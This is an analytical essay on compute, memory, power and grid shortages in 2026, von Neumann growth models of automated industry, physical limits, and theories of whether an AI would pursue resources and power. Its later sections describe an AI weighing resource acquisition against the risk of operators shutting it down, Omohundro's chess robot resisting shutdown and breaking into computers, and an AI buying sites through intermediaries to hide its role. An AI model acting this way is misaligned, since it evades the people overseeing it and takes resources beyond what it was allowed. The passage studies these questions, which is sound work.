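For grid connections, the same shortage appears as a queue, because the price of a connection doesn't rise freely until demand matches supply. The Texas grid has never had to supply much more than 90 gigawatts. At the end of 2024, large customers had asked its operator, ERCOT, for 63 gigawatts. By June 2026, McEntush reports, they had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres.

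Most of this demand may never appear. Developers often apply at several sites before they have a customer. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's \$24B Starbase*, quotes the head of the state's utility commission saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." A 2025 state law requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests. These rules make a place in the queue more expensive, which should remove some speculative requests.

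The largest sites can strain local supply even when the wider market has spare capacity. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by September 2026. Epoch AI puts their combined power at 618 megawatts. Kern reports that rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank has ordered equipment for a planned power plant and data centre in Ohio with a demand of just under 8 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* (2026). That is about 13 times the power of the six Abilene buildings. SoftBank took a \$3.7 billion charge after revising its supply plans for several data-centre projects, including this one, so buying early also carries a risk.

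### Which shortages are likely to last

The memory shortage looks temporary, though it may last for several years. DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to IT之家. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects much smaller increases from then on. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

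*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites unnamed industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that shipments will grow as makers expand production. Slower price growth doesn't by itself show that the shortage is ending, because some buyers have contracts that cap the price and others can't afford to pay more.

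Turbine waits should also shorten eventually. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects them to start falling by 2027 as new factories open. But GE Vernova is already taking reservations for 2031, so a new customer may not benefit for some time. The rise in chip rents should fade as new chips arrive, but a shortage of memory can delay those chips.

Larger buyers sometimes pay less. In September 2026 Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its pay-as-you-go rates for some of them by 17 to 21%. Gopal and Jayaprakash report in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* that it still offered discounts to customers who reserved large groups of chips for several months. Large orders also make building factories less risky for suppliers, and production may become cheaper with experience. A customer can also help pay for the capacity that will serve it. For example, GE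 Vernova collected more than half of the cash value of SoftBank's contract before delivering the equipment.

A bulk contract may lower the average price without lowering the price of the next unit. Price caps in long-term contracts cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But North American cloud companies ordered more memory after negotiating such contracts, and those additional orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

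The shortage of well-connected sites is more likely to last than the shortages of memory and turbines, which factories can make more of. Land beside existing power lines is limited, and building new lines to other sites requires routes and the consent of people who live nearby. Some of the current queue for grid connections will clear once regulators remove duplicate requests, but local opposition may grow as companies build more.

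### The political cost of buying a lot

Permission can quickly become scarce, as it did in Texas. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and that ERCOT delayed its review of new connections. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a \$24 billion SpaceX project.

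Texas may soon halt data-centre projects again. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, takes office in January 2027. She has promised to halt the projects until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Even developers whose projects go ahead will probably pay more. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) advises them to prepare for non-refundable payments towards grid construction, large financial guarantees and long contracts with minimum bills. Governor Abbott also proposed phasing out some tax breaks. These rules are meant to protect households from paying for the expansion, so part of the higher price is a cost that data centres could previously pass on to them.

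When payments are non-refundable, the buyer bears the cost of refused projects. If officials block a quarter of projects after the buyer has paid in full, each successful project costs a third more on average. If officials refuse large projects more often than small ones, refusals also make the cost per unit rise with project size, even when suppliers charge everyone the same price.

Secrecy also becomes harder to keep. Texas may deny grid access to projects that don't disclose their owners, finances and water use (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). An AI that bought sites through intermediaries to keep prices down would have to reveal who was behind them or do without the grid.

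Some conditions reduce what a bundle can produce as well as raising its cost. Texas regulators allowed a 760-megawatt data-centre campus to draw power from a neighbouring gas plant only if the campus could cut its use, or switch to backup power, within 30 minutes of a request from the grid operator, ERCOT. Without enough backup, the campus would have to stop its chips when the grid was short of power.

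Developers are already looking for ways to avoid relying on the grid. Kern finds that the Texas projects now being built generally have a customer and their own source of power. For example, the oil company Chevron is building a gas plant for Microsoft with no grid connection.

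## Making one's own inputs, and the inputs that stay fixed

An operation that makes its own chips, turbines and machines avoids suppliers' queues and rising prices. But a chip factory needs machines, materials and power, so the operation has to make those as well or buy them. If it makes them, how fast it can expand depends on how quickly its factories can supply one another.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

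The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this speed in a paper he presented at Princeton in 1932 and published in German in 1937. The English version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), describes an economy that makes its goods mostly from each other. He assumes constant returns to scale, labour and natural resources that can expand without limit, and the reinvestment of everything beyond the necessities of life.

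Each run of process $i$ uses up an amount $a_{ij}$ of good $j$ and yields $b_{ij}$ of it one period later. If $x_i$ is the number of runs, the economy can grow by a factor α each period, without changing its proportions, when

$$\alpha\sum_i a_{ij}x_i \le \sum_i b_{ij}x_i \quad \text{for every good } j.$$

The economy has to produce at least α times as much of each good as it uses up. The highest possible α depends only on the available processes.

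Suppose there are two goods and two processes, each taking a year:

| Process | Machines used up | Metal used up | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making machines | 3 | 4 tonnes | 10 machines |
| Making metal | 1 | 3 tonnes | 10 tonnes of metal |

An operation with 100 machines and 200 tonnes of metal can run the machine process 20 times and the metal process 40 times. This uses up its whole stock and yields 200 machines and 400 tonnes of metal, so α is 2. It can repeat this every year at twice the previous year's scale.

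No other mix can sustain faster growth. With 30 runs of each process, the economy would produce 2.5 times as many machines as it used up but only 1.43 times as much metal, and the shortage of metal would limit growth the following year. Starting with 200 machines and 200 tonnes of metal doesn't help in the first year, because metal still limits balanced output to 200 machines and 400 tonnes.

Improving one process has a limited effect. If making ten machines took one tonne of metal instead of four, the growth factor would rise from 2 to 2.5. If it took no metal at all, the factor would be 3.3, because making ten machines would still use up three machines. If the operation had to buy its metal and could get only 10% more each year, its output of machines could grow by only 10% a year in the long run.

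### Machines that build machines

In today's economy, workers are the input that factories can't make. If machines could do all the work, Trammell and Korinek point out, the stock of machines $K$ could grow without any new technology:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (sA - d)K.$$

Each machine can build $A$ machines a year, a share $s$ of output is reinvested, and a share $d$ of the machines wears out each year. If $A = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the stock of machines doubles every 1.7 years.

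In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion, and think output could double every few years or even months. They consider a \$100,000 robot that works about five times as many hours as a person earning \$50,000 a year. After \$25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. But this calculation uses today's wages, which robots would push down as they multiplied. They also note that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, but flies feed on complex molecules that other organisms have already made, whereas factories have to start from ore.

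The most detailed estimate relies on physical requirements instead. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, replaces workers with data centres and \$30,000 robots, and calculates the von Neumann growth rate. He assumes that technology doesn't change apart from the automation.

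| Source | Main assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A factory can build a copy of itself in two years; three quarters of factories do so | 2.5 years |
| Binder | Factories run at emergency capacity; all output is reinvested | 1.2 years |
| Binder | Factories run around the clock; all output is reinvested | 9 months |

Binder's figures account for construction delays and for mining becoming harder. He notes that they are consistent with a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar and with others that assume full automation. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds that an economy reinvesting only half of its output would double every 20 months.

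These rates apply only once the economy has the right proportions. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal for the fastest growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how long the adjustment would take if people continued to consume at least as much as they do now. With half of output reinvested and a six-month construction delay, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Energy is the slowest essential sector to expand because power plants need a lot of equipment.

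Starting with a small investment delays this growth surprisingly little. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%.

### Whether the loop would close

Von Neumann's growth rate applies only if the operation can make every input it needs, and a single missing input could hold back all the others. One reader of Binder's series suggested that this input would be the most advanced chips, which require a very complex industry with long delays. Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the total equipment and that building more chip factories could make up for the delays. He also conceded that a chip shortage might not show up in his tables because they include chips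 in a broader industry. This is a serious gap for an AI, because every automated worker in the model needs chips.

Work that machines can't do might also limit growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. This assumes that they could all learn the work. He expects machines to take over the last tasks by then.

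Another objection, that consumers wouldn't want so many goods, doesn't always hold. One reader pointed out that nobody buys a new car every other day, but machinery can be the product as well as the means of production, for example in an arms race or if whoever controls the factories wants more of them.

The doubling times are therefore estimates of what full automation would make possible. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that one can learn very little from the analyses about how likely such an explosion is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine counterarguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and reached a similar position. They found explosive growth plausible but did not think high confidence was warranted, partly because of possible physical bottlenecks.

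### When one input can't grow

Land, ores and sunlight break von Neumann's assumption that natural resources can expand without limit. Let $X$ be a bundle of everything the operation can make and $Z$ a natural resource in fixed supply, with

$$Y = X^{0.9}Z^{0.1}.$$

Doubling both inputs would double output, but doubling $X$ alone multiplies output by $2^{0.9} = 1.87$. Diminishing returns therefore reappear even though the operation has doubled everything it can make.

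| $X$ multiplied by | Output multiplied by | Output per unit of $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 251,000 | 0.25 |

The loss is small at first, but it slows an operation that builds its own inputs. If little equipment wears out, a thousandfold expansion halves the growth rate, so a doubling that once took a year takes about two. With more wear, expansion eventually stops because replacing old equipment takes up all the reinvested output. If the operation initially reinvests twice what it needs for replacement, $X$ stops growing at $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times its original size.

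Better technology can offset the shortage. If a technology level $A$ multiplies output, $A$ has to rise by 7.2% each time $X$ doubles for output to double as well. More generally, Trammell and Korinek show that if the reproducible inputs have an exponent of α, steady growth in output is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha},$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology. With α at 0.9, technology that improves by 1% a year sustains growth of 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%, which would raise that growth to at least 20%.

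With α at 0.9, technology would have to improve by about 7% a year for output to double every year. American productivity has grown by less than 2% a year since the 1930s. If technology improved by 1.5% a year, output would double about every 4.6 years in the long run. AI research might speed up progress, but Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so his yearly doublings would slow as resources became scarce.

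All of this assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between $X$ and $Z$. If it is below one, output has a ceiling unless progress reduces the amount of the resource needed per unit of output. Trammell and Korinek think this ceiling is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because natural resources would earn a rising share of income if they were becoming a bottleneck, and their share isn't rising appreciably. But this is evidence only about past growth, not about an economy a thousand times as large.

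Producers can also come to depend less on a fixed resource. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research finding that British land rents stayed almost flat after 1750, during the Industrial Revolution, while population, wages and capital grew quickly. The likely reason is that coal and steam power replaced fuel, feed for working animals and other energy from farmland and forests.

### Ores and oil

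Declining ore quality matters most for copper. Ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would lower this to about 0.15% and more than triple the equipment needed per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, most copper is bound up in ordinary rock minerals, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

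Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs do little to slow growth until ores become much poorer. Aluminium, which is far more plentiful, can also replace copper in most wiring. Oil would run short sooner. Binder calculates that building enough equipment for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. If the economy switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, it would double closer to every two years than every year.

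### Sunlight and heat

Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, according to Trammell and Korinek. But a 5,000-fold increase is only a little over 12 doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would be using energy as fast as sunlight delivers it in about 12 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans would provide 100 times the energy people use now. This is optimistic because it assumes 500 watts per square metre. Sunlight at the surface averages roughly 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and today's panels convert about a fifth of it, so panels would have to cover about a seventh of the oceans to provide that much energy.

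Copper would be a problem too. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the panels would need 20 billion tonnes, about three times all known and estimated deposits. They note that the Earth's crust contains far more, but most of it is in rock below the 0.1% threshold. Using other materials therefore seems better than mining that rock.

Heat may limit growth before sunlight does. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but nuclear fusion adds to the total. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so if fusion added half as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the temperature would rise by a factor of

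$$1.5^{1/4} \approx 1.107.$$

The Earth radiates as if it were at about 255 kelvin (−18°C), so this means about 27°C of warming. MacAskill and Moorhouse give about 25°C for a similar case.

By the same formula, one degree of warming takes extra heat equal to about 1.6% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is roughly 100 times humanity's present energy use. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) concludes that such constraints rule out explosive growth, partly because more efficient machines tend to increase total energy use. But a limit of 100 times today's energy use is more than six doublings away, so it would still allow energy use to double yearly for several years.

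Moving energy-intensive work into space would avoid both limits for a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that energy use could rise more than a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, if solar farms captured 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work. Their figure doesn't include the time needed to launch and build the farms. The work would have to stay in space, since any power sent to Earth would heat the planet just as fusion would.

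## How much an AI would choose to acquire

An AI could expand enormously before reaching physical limits, but it might not choose to. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gave the original argument that it would. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals would not necessarily be harmless. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He expected it to resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. More space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and an AI might not care whom it hurts to get them.

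Bostrom lists ways an AI could use far more resources than it needs to run. Extra computers let it think faster and for longer, and extra material provides backups and defences. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to calculate better plans for that planet and to protect it. He also expects expansion to take less effort once an AI can build a spacecraft that copies itself, because a single launch could eventually bring in the resources of many galaxies. Expansion might then continue indefinitely even if returns declined steeply.

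He allows that an AI without such efficient technology may not find expansion worthwhile, and that competitors may have already taken everything within a latecomer's reach.

### The objection and the reply

The objection from diminishing returns is that an AI will stop acquiring compute once the benefit of another chip falls below its cost, even if the chip would still be useful. It assumes only that compute always costs something and that the benefit of each additional chip keeps shrinking. The benefit shrinks partly because other inputs stay fixed and partly because an AI that has almost reached its goal has little left to gain.

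An AI that keeps adding chips while its other inputs stay fixed will eventually get less output from each additional chip. If it adds data, energy and laboratories in proportion, it can get as much output from the second bundle as from the first. Even then, its chance of reaching a single goal levels off near 100%, large purchases push up prices, and some natural resources remain fixed. How much the AI acquires therefore depends on its goal and its costs as well as its production function.

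### A rule for when to stop

Let $G(n)$ be the value the AI expects to achieve with $n$ bundles. Suppose another bundle has a price $c$, measured in the same units. Suppose also that trying to get it carries a probability $q$ of losing everything, for example because the AI's operators notice and shut it down, and that the delay reduces the value of the result by a share $d$. The AI should acquire the bundle if

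$$(1-q)(1-d)\,G(n+1) - c > G(n).$$

When $q$ and $d$ are small, this is approximately

$$G(n+1) - G(n) > c + (q+d)\,G(n+1).$$

The AI stops acquiring resources when one more bundle of inputs would advance its goal only as much as getting the bundle would set that goal back, counting risk and delay. The same risk or delay sets the AI back more as its position improves, because it has more to lose.

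The delay caused by acquiring resources can be reason enough for an AI to acquire none. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only make the person wait longer.

Damage to anything else the AI values also counts against acquiring more resources. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. This is weak evidence, because it shows only what a model answers, not what it would do.

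Gallow argues that an action's drawbacks for an AI depend on what the AI doesn't want. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of π, for example, might not want to take time away from its calculations. People who assume that a superintelligent AI would find only minor drawbacks in any action are therefore assuming something about its desires.

The table applies the rule to two kinds of goal. The returns are those in use, meaning how output responds to more bundles.

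| Returns in use | Goal that can be fully met | Goal that grows with output |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Stops when the remaining gain is below the cost, with success less certain because certainty takes so many bundles | Stops when a bundle's extra output is worth less than its cost, which may be late if bundles are cheap |
| Constant | Stops when success is nearly certain, although each bundle still adds as much output as the first | Returns give no reason to stop; rising prices, risk or delay can |
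| Increasing | May need a large expansion to get anywhere, then stops near certainty | Each bundle is worth more than the last; stops only if costs catch up or returns stop increasing |

### One case in numbers

Suppose returns are constant and the AI has a goal that can be fully met and is worth 100 points. Each bundle again allows ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. Acquiring another bundle subtracts 0.2 points, carries a 1% risk of shutdown and delays the result enough to reduce its value by 0.5%.

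| Bundle | Expected value with it | Gain | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 87.8 | 22.7 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 95.8 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 4th | 98.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 5th | 99.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The AI stops at four bundles. A fifth would allow ten more attempts, as the first did, but those attempts would add less than they cost.

The other cells come from changing how many attempts $n$ bundles provide. In the next table, output is proportional to $n^{0.5}$, $n$ or $n^{1.5}$, and the costs stay the same. For the growing goal, value is proportional to output, and the price is 0.2% of what the first bundle produces.

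| Returns in use | Bundles acquired, goal that can be fully met | Bundles acquired, goal that grows with output |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 6 | 32 |
| Constant | 4 | 66 |
| Increasing | 3 | 100 |

Diminishing returns make the AI with the growing goal acquire less, in line with the objection, but the AI with the limited goal acquires more because it needs more bundles to become reasonably sure of success. It stops at a 92% chance of success, compared with 98.5% under constant returns.

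The numbers for the growing goal depend on the assumption that every bundle brings a new risk of losing everything. With constant returns, a 1% risk would stop the AI at about 100 bundles even if bundles were free and arrived immediately. If the AI could get a thousand bundles in one attempt with the same 1% risk, it would take them all. It would also continue past 100 bundles if its extra resources lowered the risk.

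The AI with the limited goal would decline even a larger offer. With four bundles, it already has a 98.5% chance of success, so even unlimited resources could add only 1.5 points. In this example, the losses from risk and delay would be slightly larger than that gain. In general, an AI with a 99% chance of success should refuse any acquisition that carries more than a 1% risk of ruining the goal, however many resources it would gain.

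In one of Bostrom's best-known examples, an AI only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check its count, because every check would make a mistake slightly less likely. Bostrom specifies that this happens only if acquiring resources has no relevant cost. Even small costs would limit how much the AI acquired. If all the costs in the bundle example fell a hundredfold, the AI would acquire eight bundles instead of four.

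With his self-copying spacecraft, the AI would not need to repeat this calculation for each bundle, since later resources would arrive without the AI putting in any more. It would compare the whole benefit with the resources and risk involved in the launch. If the launch took few enough resources and was safe enough, even an AI with a modest goal could start an unlimited expansion.

An impatient AI might still pursue such an expansion. Bostrom points out that an AI that discounts future resources also discounts future costs at the same rate. The delay in the worked example is different because it postpones the goal itself.

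The two kinds of goal can also be hard to tell apart in practice. An AI told to make a trillion paperclips could fully meet its goal, but until it got close to a trillion, it would behave much like an AI told to make as many as possible.

### A universe where resources are free to take

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove conditions under which an agent would take resources. Their model divides a universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions, which determines what it can do in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent chooses the plan whose final state has the highest total value across all regions.

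Their main tool is a *cheap lunch*, a plan for one region that returns any resources it needs at the start and yields extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build and later produce more than that. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every best plan includes taking resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

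"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a universe made of bits, where an agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one.

The general theorems hold whether returns rise or fall, because a cheap lunch causes no lasting loss, so any positive gain is enough. In the bit universe, returns are constant, with one bit burned for each bit changed, until no zeros remain. Even with constant returns, a goal that the agent can fully meet limits how much it takes. If the neglected region has 100 bits and there are only 30 zeros elsewhere, the agent needs to burn only 30 bits and has no reason to burn the other 70.

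Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant energy in space wouldn't by itself protect the Earth. An agent with enough uses for energy would take it from both places, unless taking the Earth's energy used more resources than it gained. They think this exception is unlikely to apply, given how much energy sunlight and plants provide. But their model assumes that the agent knows the result of every action, and it doesn't separately represent rivals who might fight back. In the rule above, this amounts to setting $q$ and $d$ to zero, which removes two of the main reasons to stop acquiring resources.

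### Agents with random desires

Gallow assumes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants, so he treats its desires as random. For any two options, those desires are equally likely to favour either one. When there are more than two, he finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to make choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

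An agent can have more choices without having more resources or being safer. Gallow describes an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires will often prefer it, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing the agent.

Critics reply that his models contain no action that corresponds to gaining resources. They also object to comparing one complete plan with another. Suppose an AI can either act now, which gives it a choice of 10 outcomes, or first gain resources, which gives it a choice of 100 different ones. If its desires are random, an outcome from the 100 is as likely to be worse than one from the 10 as it is to be better. But the best of all 110 outcomes is among the 100 in 91% of cases, so the AI will usually gain resources first.

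This reply seems right for an AI whose resources open up more outcomes without any drawback, and the bias towards more choices that Gallow identifies supports it. But he notes that new technology can also make the future less predictable, which creates an opposing bias. Which bias is stronger depends on the decision. His framework includes no production function or assumption about returns, so it can't be used to determine how much an agent would acquire. The assumption of random desires is also doubtful for real AI systems, because training shapes what they do.

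### Power as a wider choice of outcomes

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it. If that position also improves the agent's prospects in every direction, any agent that maximises expected value and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, even at some small risk. General-purpose resources come closest to this second case.

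Most real choices involve trade-offs, so there may be no single way to rank positions by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one prefers the first position, which guarantees success, to the second, which gives it a 92% chance. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

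Tarsney leaves open how strongly agents would prefer more power, but suggests that this could be calculated by assuming, for example, that the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ outcomes then has an average value of $k/(k+1)$.

| Outcomes available | Average value of the best one | Largest risk worth taking to get there from the row above |
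|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | |
| 110 | 0.991 | 8% |
| 1,110 | 0.999 | 0.8% |

The risk here is the chance of ending up with an outcome worth nothing, and the calculation uses average values. An agent would almost always want more options if getting them carried no risk, but the risk it would accept for more shrinks quickly as it gains them. This result depends on how the values of outcomes are assumed to be distributed. If excellent outcomes were extremely rare, a thousand additional options could be worth more than the first hundred.

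Tarsney's framework makes no assumption about how much power each unit of resources provides. It does assume a finite set of outcomes, so value always has a maximum and every goal can in principle be fully met. He concludes that a good chance of near-absolute power would tempt most agents of this kind, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many competing powers, his results are much less useful for predicting what an agent would do.

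### Whether an AI can obtain every input

The argument that an AI can avoid diminishing returns by scaling all its inputs together applies only to an AI that can buy or build whatever it lacks. It doesn't apply to an AI with a fixed allowance of compute, or to one that can get more chips but not more data, electricity or laboratory time. Such an AI's returns fall when it adds more of the inputs it can get, as the scaling laws and the CES function describe.

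The AI systems of 2026 seem much closer to the second case. Companies bought the chips, turbines and sites in that year's record spending, and people at those companies decided how to divide them between training, research and customers. Even when agents did substantial research, they generally worked with inputs that others supplied, as METR's agents did in the NanoGPT test. Those agents' returns fell much faster than people's, so their own limitations probably mattered as well as the missing inputs.

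This evidence shows who controlled the inputs, not what AI systems would acquire if they controlled them. A compute budget also limits an AI only while the AI stays within it. The chess robot in Omohundro's talk gets around its limits by breaking into other machines. Those machines would come with electricity, cooling and perhaps useful data, so a successful break-in could give the AI a fairly balanced mix of inputs. It would not provide a chip factory or a power station, and each attempt would risk discovery.

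A company that runs such systems can already obtain nearly every input, and its revenue can grow with its output. The right-hand column of the table therefore describes the company better than it describes the AI.
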